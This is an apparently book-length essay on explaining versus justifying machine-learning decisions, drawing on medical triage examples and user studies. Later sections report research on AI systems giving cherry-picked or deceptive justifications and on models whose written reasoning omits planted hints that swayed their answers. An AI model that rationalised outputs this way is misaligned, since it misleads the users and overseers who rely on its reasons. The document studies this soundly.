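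The hospital could instead add the blood oxygen reading to its rule. If it admitted the younger asthmatics with low readings, its wrong decisions would fall from 160 to 150. But the reading would then be one of the learner's features, and the nurse could no longer use it as an independent check.

### A program that kept its reasons

Programs that give sound advice without containing the reasons for it predate modern machine learning. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared them to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example was an expert system that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not much larger than the useful one.

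An early version of the system could produce explanations only by translating its code into English. If a patient had high calcium, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. In informal trials in 1979, one user wanted to know why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The programmers had needed such knowledge to write the rules, but the program could run without it.

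Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so.

1. The developer supplies facts about causes. For example, digitalis can encourage other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to a deadly rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium and high calcium have the same effect.
2. The developer also supplies general principles of treatment. One is that if some condition makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, patients with that condition should get less of the drug.
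3. The writing program searches the facts for conditions that fit the principle, and finds low potassium and high calcium.
4. It writes an instruction to check for each condition and reduce the dose, and it stores the facts that led to the instruction.

When a doctor asked why the new system wanted to know a patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could look up the stored facts and give the medical reason. That reason supported a lower dose but not a particular number, because the developer supplied any numerical constants by hand.

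XPLAIN's answers were justifications, since they concerned hearts and drugs. They were also a true history of the program, because the writing program had used those same facts to produce the instruction. A learned model has no such history. The triage model subtracts 0.08 for asthma because that number fitted past deaths, and its training involved no medical reasoning that could have been recorded. A person who wants to justify its outputs has to find reasons from another source.

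### Turning a prediction into an argument

By 2017, machine learning researchers were treating justification as a subject in its own right. Biran and Cotton (2017) named it alongside explanation in the title of their survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. They predicted that justifying automated decisions would "only become more crucial", in a passage quoted by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*.

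The evidence-sorting program that Biran and McKeown published that year, described earlier, starts by calculating two numbers for each feature:

effect = θᵢ · xᵢ

importance = θᵢ · (average of xᵢ over training cases in the predicted class)

Here θᵢ is the feature's weight in a linear model. The effect is what the feature contributed to this prediction, and the importance is what it usually contributes to predictions of this kind. The program labels features by comparing the two. Suppose a recent rise in price usually counts strongly towards a prediction that a stock will go up. If it does so again, the program labels it normal evidence. If it has little effect this time, the program labels it missing evidence. A feature that seldom matters but has a large effect on this prediction is exceptional evidence. Features that count against the prediction get matching labels, and the program drops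 any feature whose importance and effect are both small.

It then fills in sentence templates for the remaining features, adds definitions from Wikipedia, and puts related sentences together. The missing evidence is perhaps the most useful part, because a list of large contributions would not show that something expected was absent.

Biran and McKeown tested the texts on 33 people recruited online, with no special investing experience. For each question, participants saw a prediction of whether an unnamed stock would rise over the next ten business days, and said whether they would buy or avoid the stock. Some questions also included a chart of the main features, the text, or both.

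| Shown with the prediction | Correct decisions | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 2.54 |
| Chart | 29% | 3.17 |
| Text | 29% | 3.21 |
| Chart and text | 32% | 3.38 |

The additions significantly improved people's decisions, but even the best result is far below the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would give. The published precision and recall imply that about 79 per cent of the stocks rose, so buying all of them would have been right that often. People bought only about 22 per cent of the stocks when they saw the prediction alone, and about 31 per cent with the chart and text. Some of the improvement probably came from buying more often, but people also chose better, as the stocks they bought rose 68 per cent of the time instead of 57.

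The study also could not show whether outside evidence helps. Apart from the definitions, the texts described the 23 features the classifier used, and the researchers hid the companies' names so that nobody could draw on anything else they knew.

### Pointing at a picture

Researchers in computer vision made a similar distinction between explaining a network and arguing for its answer. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, call an explanation *introspective* if it reflects how a network reached its decision, for example by identifying the part of a picture to which the network gave the most weight when it answered "skiing". A *justification* gives the sort of evidence a person would give, such as that the man is on a snowy hill wearing skis. An earlier system by Hendricks and colleagues produced only justifications, describing the distinctive attributes of the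 object in a picture without access to any particular classifier.

Park and colleagues' own system answers questions about pictures and tries to provide both kinds of explanation.

1. One network turns the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by a list of numbers. Another turns the question into numbers.
2. The system combines the two and gives every cell a weight. These weights form the first attention map, which is the introspective part.
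3. It adds up the cells according to their weights, combines the total with the question, and chooses the most probable of 3,000 possible answers.
4. It then combines the chosen answer with the picture and the question, and calculates a second attention map.
5. A text generator receives the cells weighted by the second map, along with the question and the answer, and writes a justification one word at a time.

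The two maps can differ. For one picture of a skier, the first covered the skis and legs, while the second covered other evidence mentioned in the sentence. Park and colleagues accept that the sentence may not describe how the system reached its answer, and rely on the first map to show this. But attention is not always reliable evidence of how a system reached its answer. In the beer review experiment described earlier, it gave little sign of which words the network depended on.

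A more serious weakness is that the system chooses its answer first and then generates a justification for it. The training examples came from people who were shown pictures with an answer attached and asked to complete a sentence after "because". For 18,030 pictures of activities, the answer was always correct. The text generator therefore learned how people justify correct answers, but in use it receives whatever answer the system has chosen. If the system mistook skiing for snowboarding, the generator would have to justify snowboarding.

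It is also unclear whether the reasons rely on features that played no part in the answer. Both parts of the system work from the same picture, so the answer may have depended on the snow. The triage model, by contrast, clearly did not use blood oxygen.

### Evidence for a verdict

Automated fact-checking looks for evidence beyond the statement it checks. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification.

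Guo and colleagues take an example of manual fact-checking from a 2020 presidential debate. Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact rated this false. Manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. The second figure depends on the starting date, so it would not justify the verdict on its own. Guo and colleagues say that a justification must also explain how the evidence bears on the claim and what assumptions it needs.

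Whether such evidence is an outside feature depends on whether the program used it. Some early programs judged claims by their wording alone, so the job figures would be outside features for them. The figures could support or defeat a verdict without having influenced it. A program that retrieves the figures and bases its verdict on them has used them as inputs. Explaining how it used them gives a feature explanation, though the figures may still be good evidence about the claim.

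Guo and colleagues mostly have the second sort of program in mind. They want a justification to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, whether or not the verdict is correct. A newspaper reader would probably care more about whether the figures are right. Many fact-checking programs don't check this and assume that a source such as Wikipedia is reliable, so Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

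### Treating a prediction as a belief

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who correctly guesses which horse will win a race has a true belief but not knowledge, because nothing justified the guess. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (Virani, Iyer and Yang, 2020) applies this idea to classifiers by treating a prediction as a belief and looking for its justification in similar training examples.

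For a new case x, their program finds the training cases that lie within a distance ε of it. It does this for the original inputs, for the activations in chosen layers of the network, or for both. It then collects the correct labels of these neighbours into a set, J(x), which it leaves empty if any chosen layer contains no neighbours. The result is one of three verdicts:

- **"I know":** J(x) contains the predicted label and no other.
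- **"I may know":** J(x) contains the predicted label and at least one other.
- **"I don't know":** J(x) is empty or does not contain the predicted label.

This can reveal when a network gives a high probability to an answer about a case unlike anything in its training data, which neither the network's own confidence nor its average accuracy would show. But the verdicts depend on ε. Every verdict is "I don't know" if ε is tiny, because no case has neighbours, and "I may know" if it is huge, because every case has neighbours with every label. Virani and colleagues choose the value that produces the most "I know" verdicts on a separate set of examples.

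Suppose the hospital had training records that resembled the thousand patients and showed who needed care. Every patient would get "I may know", because each of the four groups contains people who need care and people who do not. This would be a fair warning that age and asthma don't determine who needs care. But the program could not determine it either, because the training records contain no blood oxygen readings.

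The main objection is that this justification comes from inside the learning pipeline, so it can repeat the learner's mistakes. In the real pneumonia records, asthmatics often survived because they received intensive care. A classifier might predict that an asthmatic will survive, and if the nearby training cases are all survivors, the prediction is labeled "I know". The hospital would still be wrong to take this as a reason to send the patient home. Virani and colleagues drop the requirement that a belief be true, because checking its truth may be impractical, so their "knowledge" can be false. Their method is useful for finding unfamiliar or ambiguous cases, but it can't show whether the training labels measure what the hospital needs to know.

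### Judging a decision by the system's behaviour

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from a short account that predicts the system's behaviour, even if it does not describe the system's inner workings.

Zerilli argues partly by comparison with people. If a town council bans tall buildings, the public wants to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most councillors, such as a wish to protect nearby parks, and doesn't ask for scans of their brains. Human brains are at least as hard to read as neural networks, so Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that does a person's job. An account of the machine's outputs must be brief enough to understand. It must also predict those outputs much better than chance, because otherwise the reasons it gives may have had nothing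 to do with the decision.

Zerilli often puts such accounts in terms of beliefs and desires, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict a chess program's next move more easily by supposing that it wants to win than by studying its electronics, whether or not it literally wants anything. In the sort of case Zerilli favours, LIME revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who knows that snow is not part of a wolf can conclude that the classifier had a bad reason. Zerilli emphasises that the account only helps people who already know the subject to assess the decision, and does not justify anything by itself.

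The false triage formula from an earlier section is a difficult case for this view because it is short and predicts every decision correctly. A doctor who relied on it would think that the model had treated the woman's asthma as a danger and still classified her as safe enough to go home. That would make the decision seem better supported than it is. Zerilli could also require the account to predict scores, but he would then be asking for more than an account of what the system decides.

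Even a true account of which features a classifier used may not tell users whether there are good reasons to believe its output, which is what many of them want to know. A picture that the classifier calls "wolf" because of the snow may still show a wolf. Philosophers distinguish between there being good reasons for a belief and somebody holding the belief for those reasons. Zerilli's method mainly tests the second. He recognises part of this gap and illustrates it with the asthma pattern. Knowing that a model associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia is not enough to judge its advice, because one also has to know that patients with asthma were given intensive care.

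### What doctors owe their patients

Several writers on medical ethics argue that patients need to know whether there are good reasons for a decision much more than they need to know how a machine reached it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) points out that doctors used aspirin and statins without understanding how the drugs worked, because trials had shown that they helped. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws on Singapore's experience, likewise recommends that regulators be able to judge unexplainable medical AI by its justifiability.

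The comparison with aspirin works better for a hospital choosing a tool than for a patient. A trial would show that the triage model makes the right decision for 84 per cent of patients, which is a reason to use it. But the figure for younger asthmatics is only 70 per cent, and the woman has to decide whether to trust the model in her own case.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, set a stricter standard. A medical decision must fit the patient's values, and the patient must be able to see that it does. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. An algorithm designed to maximise a combination of length and quality of life recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, without giving a reason. The algorithm's good average record doesn't justify the recommendation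 to Alice, who may care more about those six months than its designers assumed. It also wouldn't be enough for a doctor who had known her for thirty years to say "trust me", because the doctor might well be right but would still be making the choice for her.

Likewise, the 10 per cent chance that the woman with asthma will need care does not by itself determine whether she should go home. Sending her home is better if a wrong discharge would be less than 9⅓ times (56 divided by 6) as bad as an unnecessary admission. Before anyone had measured her oxygen, the limit was 2⅓ times. A patient who lives alone and far from the hospital might reasonably think a wrong discharge would be worse than that and ask for a bed.

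Muralidharan and colleagues propose adding a second system that writes possible justifications for the first system's recommendations. These need not describe how the first system works. They base this idea on a program that gives reasons for identifying a bird as a western grebe, although nobody has reason to think the classifier used the same features. In Alice's case, the second system might write that chemotherapy would give her only six more months, in moderate discomfort. The doctor would check the medical facts, and Alice could reply that six months is what she wants. They would then reject the recommendation, which shows that a justification can be useful even when it fails to support the recommendation.

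They also argue that a true feature explanation can do harm. Suppose an algorithm recommends palliative care to a patient called Hal, and LIME shows that it gave a lot of weight to the fact that he plays badminton. Hal may reject the advice as absurd. But chemotherapy would cause nausea and mouth sores, and Hal, who loves food, would not want to spend his last months like that. Palliative care is right for him even though the algorithm recommended it for a poor reason.

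One objection is that patients would feel alienated from advice reached in this way. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that it would be irrational to reject a well-supported conclusion because someone else reached it badly. For example, people can oppose slavery for the wrong reasons, but that is no argument for slavery. They even think it is acceptable for doctors to withhold an irrelevant and distracting account of how the algorithm worked.

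That reply is convincing only if Hal's dislike of nausea is a sufficient justification by itself, in which case he doesn't need the algorithm. If he also relies on the algorithm's good record, the badminton is relevant because it suggests that the algorithm may be unreliable for people like him, and a doctor who withheld it would be hiding evidence.

A system designed to find reasons may also find them for bad advice. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) acknowledge that justifications can merely placate people, and they are sceptical about automating them because they doubt that a machine can decide between competing values. They distinguish between *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, and *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but he lacks a good normative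 one because he knows he could see his doctor instead without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think that tools such as LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to, whereas a justification only has to offer normative reasons.

Babic and colleagues model justification on an appeal court, whose judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and do not try to discover what really moved the judge. They allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the judge took a bribe. This exception also matters for machines, because a serious fault in how a learner produced an output can remove any reason to rely on that output. If the woman's doctor learned that the triage model gives asthmatics low scores because earlier asthmatic patients received intensive care, her score of 0.02 would not be a good reason to send her home, though her normal blood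 oxygen still would be.

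## How can we tell whether a justification is good?

Faithfulness is the wrong test for a justification because a justification does not describe how the learner reached its output. A statement can be faithful and still be useless as a justification. For example, "The woman's asthma lowered her score" is true, but it is not a reason to send her home.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations that help people decide whether to follow a system's advice. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for this purpose, though they accept that a faithful account may help a developer find faults. Plausibility is not enough either, because false reasons can be convincing. A good justification should meet five other conditions:

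1. The facts it cites are true.
2. Those facts make the output more likely to be correct.
3. They come from outside the learning pipeline.
4. Somebody has looked for facts that count against the output.
5. Nobody could have made a comparable case just as easily for a wrong output.

The condition about the pipeline prevents people from counting the same fact twice. Suppose someone defends the decision to send the woman home by pointing out that she is not over 65. Younger patients do need hospital care less often, but the model has already used her age, and it sends home only patients of 65 or under. Of the 500 patients it sends home, 430 (86 per cent) can safely go. If you know only that the model has sent a patient home, learning that the patient is 65 or under leaves that figure at 86 per cent.

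### What a favourable fact is worth

Suppose a system is right 84 per cent of the time, as the triage model is. A second program looks for a favourable fact to support each output, and finds one for 90 per cent of the right outputs and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Among a thousand outputs, 756 right ones and 128 wrong ones then come with a favourable fact. The chance that an output is right, once you have heard such a fact, is

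756 / (756 + 128) ≈ 85.5%

The justification therefore raises your confidence by only 1.5 percentage points, even if the fact is true and relevant. You would learn more if the program found nothing, because the chance would then fall to about 72 per cent (84 of 116).

In general, the odds that an output is right change like this:

odds after = odds before × P(fact found | right) / P(fact found | wrong)

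The next table keeps the first rate at 90 per cent and varies the second.

| Favourable fact found for wrong outputs | Chance that the output is right after hearing one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 90.4% |
| 20% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 99.0% |

A fact's value as evidence also depends on why someone reported it. A normal oxygen reading is four times as common among patients who can safely go home as among those who cannot, so it raises the woman's chance of being safe at home from 70 to 90 per cent, but only if the nurse would have reported a low reading too.

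Now suppose a program searches ten measurements and reports one that supports sending the patient home. Each measurement is as informative as blood oxygen and independent of the others once we know whether the patient needs care. The chance of finding at least one that supports sending her home is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, even if she needs care, and almost 100 per cent if she doesn't. A reported normal result therefore raises the woman's chance of being safe only from 70 to 72 per cent.

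A justification can mislead if the program leaves out bad news. Suppose three of a patient's ten results are normal and seven are not. A doctor who heard only about the three normal results, and took them at face value, would put the patient's chance of being safe at over 99 per cent. With all ten results, it is below 1 per cent.

### Defending a discriminatory system with true facts

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how much a dishonest organisation could achieve by selecting facts in this way. They used public records from Florida that show whether defendants reoffended within two years. They built a deliberately racist system that ranked defendants by race and used the ranking to label them high or low risk.

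A second program justified each label with a statistic that did not mention race, age or sex. For example, one statistic might be that people with the same charge and number of earlier convictions as the defendant reoffend significantly less often than average. Each statistic involved at most two facts about the defendant, and anyone could check it against 4,937 past cases. However, the program tried every combination of facts without correcting for the number of attempts, so some of the differences probably arose by chance.

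In 1,235 new cases, the program could justify 88 per cent of the racist system's decisions. It could justify 91 per cent of the decisions based on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts had used for these defendants, and 83 per cent of decisions made at random. In 68 per cent of cases it could have justified either label.

According to the published counts, the program could produce a justification for the correct label in 92 per cent of cases and for the incorrect label in 77 per cent. If a system is right 84 per cent of the time, we can calculate that being given such a justification would raise the probability that its decision is right to about 86 per cent.

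Auditors who can see many cases have a better chance of detecting the problem. Zhou and Joachims measured how often people to whom a justification applied had received the same decision. The average was 61 per cent for the racist system and 67 per cent for the COMPAS decisions, a difference too small to expose the racism. But when they allowed statistics that included race, the average rose to 92 per cent for the racist system and only 69 per cent for COMPAS. Auditors could make this comparison from the decisions and case records, without any official justifications. The study was a simulation, so we don't know how many defendants would have accepted the reasons.

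A justification can fail to separate right from wrong decisions even if nobody intends to deceive. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, studied a system that monitors industrial sensors. When a reading looks odd, a conventional program decides whether the process changed, the instrument failed or something corrupted the data. A language model then explains the decision in two or three sentences. Six automatic rules screen the explanation. For example, it must name the cause the program chose, and every number in it must appear in the evidence.

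Of 1,300 explanations covering 260 incidents, 1,296 passed the rules. The program had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of those incidents, and every accepted explanation of them repeated the wrong decision, as the rules required. Klymenko rated a sample of 50 accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. The design achieved its purpose of stopping the language model from changing decisions or inventing numbers. But operators would receive an acceptable explanation almost every time, whether or not the decision was right, so an explanation gave them no reason to trust a decision more than the program's 90 per cent accuracy warranted.

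Klymenko also gave the four language models the evidence without the program's decision and asked them to name the cause. The most accurate model agreed with the program in 62 per cent of the incidents the program got right and 65 per cent (17 of 26) of those it got wrong, so checking the program against the models would not have helped much to find its errors.

### How people respond to reasons

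In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent of people agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94 per cent, and "because I have to make copies" raised it to 93 per cent, although everybody in the queue had to make copies. Psychologists call such an empty reason *placebic*. The empty reason made no difference when the person had 20 pages to copy. 24 per cent agreed with or without it, while 42 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

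Later studies of placebic explanations from computers have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes two of them. In one, placebic explanations increased trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In the other, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In the paper's own experiment with chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebic ones. Testing what people can do may therefore distinguish good explanations from empty ones better than measuring how much they trust the system.

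Real reasons can also persuade people to accept bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the law questions. Everyone the AI helped saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences. For the law questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer. A researcher had prepared these arguments for right and wrong answers alike. They were justifications, since they had nothing to do with how the AI had chosen.

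People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when the system also highlighted the words supporting its answer. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on both the beer reviews and the law questions. It raised their accuracy on book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

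Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, split 80 people into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 difficult claims to check. One group had no help, another read passages from Wikipedia, and a third read ChatGPT's verdict and its reasons.

| Help given | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
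| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People with no help judged about 59 per cent of the claims correctly, and about 49 per cent of those ChatGPT got wrong. ChatGPT's explanations saved a lot of time, but when they were wrong, people who read them did worse than people with no help. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

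These comparisons combine the effect of the system's answer with the effect of its explanation. Three more recent trials separate the two by always showing the answer but including an explanation only some of the time.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people to decide whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people accepted the system's answer.

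| Study | Right answers, without and with reasons | Wrong answers, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Palod and colleagues | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |

In all three trials, acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones, so the reasons may have helped people a little to tell the two apart. But Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested for one, and Palod and colleagues had only 25 people in each group. None of the trials suggests that reasons made people better at rejecting wrong answers.

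Mishra and colleagues also tested a cue that was designed not to indicate whether the advice was right. Their system assessed each car separately from its photographs and from its specifications, and some participants could see whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Yet when people could see that the assessments agreed, they accepted right advice more often (80 instead of 71 per cent) and rejected wrong advice less often (25 instead of 37.5 per cent). Seeing that the assessments disagreed had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that people had learned more about the system's reasoning but nothing new about the car.

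Explanations don't always increase acceptance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen, but they did not accept significantly more of the system's recommendations.

### Persuasive arguments for false conclusions

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation written to support the wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by a further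 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

Participants noticed some bad logic. They believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation, even if true, would not support the verdict. But checking facts is hard even for researchers. One of the paper's trivia examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

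People can be just as open to bad arguments in a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. Both kinds of argument changed people's beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that argued for conspiracies as more informative. However, arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of the false arguments.

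### Reasons that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their example is a program that predicts whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, you must trust the program or solve the maze yourself. If the program draws a path, you can check whether it crosses a wall. A valid path is an ideal justification because it proves that the maze has a way through. If the path crosses a wall, you learn less, since a different route might still exist.

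Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern fits the theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed this after the results were published, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

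Their theory also suggests that links to sources should help more than reasons alone, and Kim and colleagues found some support for this. Without explanations, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 per cent. But when people saw both links and an explanation, they agreed with 77 per cent of the wrong answers, so most of the benefit disappeared. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. Participants answered correctly 60 per cent of the time when they clicked and 49 per cent when they didn't, though more careful people may also have been more likely to click.

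Readers can also check for themselves whether an explanation contradicts itself. One explanation in the same study included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83 per cent when the explanations were consistent.

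A system can also show people the case against its answer. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The argument against it cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had been there, and treated Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting "more than 13." Seeing both sides made people less likely to be misled by ChatGPT, but no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages.

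Palod and colleagues found that arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54 to 47 per cent and raised acceptance of right ones from 60 to 68 per cent, as a good justification should. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54 to 47 per cent amounts to about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. Participants found the one-sided arguments more helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written them after the answer was produced.

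### Can we score justifications with a rubric?

Teachers often mark essays with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that helps different markers give similar grades. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) designed a rubric for explanations. They collected about 26,000 explanations from people and six language models. Each explanation supported an answer to a multiple-choice question testing common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension or essay grading.

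The rubric sorts explanations into three types. A *commentary* states a choice and a reason for it, a *justification* adds evidence, and an *argument* also contains emotional appeals or qualifying phrases. Raters then answer yes-or-no questions about quality. A good commentary must be grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent. A good justification must also cite plausible evidence, and a good argument must meet all these standards and make the writer's position clear.

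The two human raters agreed closely, with scores of 0.86 for the type of explanation and 0.88 for the detailed questions, on a measure the researchers designed themselves. The rubric is also good for finding certain faults. For example, the researchers used it to find that poor explanations from language models were usually too wordy, while those from people were more often incoherent.

However, the rubric measures whether the evidence is plausible, not whether it is true. The sentence "She can go home because her blood oxygen is normal, and patients of her age with normal readings usually recover safely" could score well even if nobody had measured her oxygen. The rubric also doesn't measure whether the writer looked for contrary evidence. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues deliberately kept explanations of wrong answers in their collection and acknowledge that the rubric does not directly assess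 the quality of the reasoning.

A well-written justification can still be badly reasoned. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models answered questions from a graduate economics exam and explained their answers. On the ordinary versions of the questions, 86 per cent of the responses contained coherent reasoning, but only 58 per cent contained correct reasoning.

A rubric score could still help us judge whether an answer is right, but the same score can be a good sign on one task and a bad sign on another. On three of Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' four tasks, answers with evidence were right more often than those with only a reason. But on the logical fallacy questions, language models tended to write the most elaborate type of explanation when they were wrong.

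A hospital could test how much a pass on a rubric should raise its confidence in a system's decision. It would collect justifications for sending patients home, including some patients who later turned out to need a bed, and have raters score them without knowing the outcomes. If the system were right 84 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the justifications for right decisions passed along with 80 per cent of those for wrong ones, a pass would raise confidence to about 85.5 per cent, the same increase as before. To do better, the raters would probably have to check the patients' records as well as the prose.

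## Which kind of explanation does a language model give of itself?

Suppose the hospital tries a language model in place of the triage formula. A doctor gives it the notes on the 40-year-old woman with asthma and asks whether she can go home. The model answers yes. When the doctor asks why, it replies, "Her blood oxygen is normal, though young patients with asthma are easy to misjudge."

The remark about oxygen is a true feature explanation if the reading was in the notes from the start and a low reading would have changed the answer. If the nurse added the reading only after the model had answered, it can't have affected the answer, and the same words are a justification. If the reading was in the notes but the model would have sent the woman home whatever it was, the remark is a rationalisation, although a normal reading is still good news about her.

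If the remark about asthma is an error explanation, it is true when the model makes more mistakes with young asthmatics than with other patients. But it may instead be a stock warning that the model attaches to most medical answers.

The doctor can't settle this by studying the wording. Settling it would require checking when the reading arrived, running the model again with a low reading, and comparing the model's decisions with what happened to many patients.

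### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Language models write one token at a time, and everything a model has written so far is part of the input for its next token. Many models therefore work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and they call a model trained to produce long chains of thought a *reasoning model*. The text can help the model reach the right answer. For example, a model may multiply two large numbers correctly only because it has written down the intermediate results.

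But a model's answer need not follow from its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. Lyu and colleagues guaranteed that the answer followed from the reasoning by having the model translate a question into a computer program, then running the program to get the answer. This works only for questions that a program can express.

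An explanation written after an answer can't have helped produce that answer. The model can reread the conversation, and it may repeat some of the internal calculations behind its answer. It may also just write the kind of reason people usually give for such an answer.

### Planting a hint

To find out whether a model leaves things out, researchers plant an influence that they know about. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) contains a simple version. The researchers took 100 stories in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose the ones whose authors readers most clearly considered to be in the wrong. They gave each story to a small reasoning model twice, once with an added sentence reporting that an expert disagreed with this verdict. If the model condemns the author without the sentence and sides with the author when the sentence is there, the sentence is the obvious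 suspect, and a faithful account should mention it. (The model's answers also vary from run to run, so an occasional flip could be chance.)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models were common. According to Young, they planted clues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The clues influenced the models' answers on several tasks but were not mentioned in the written reasoning.

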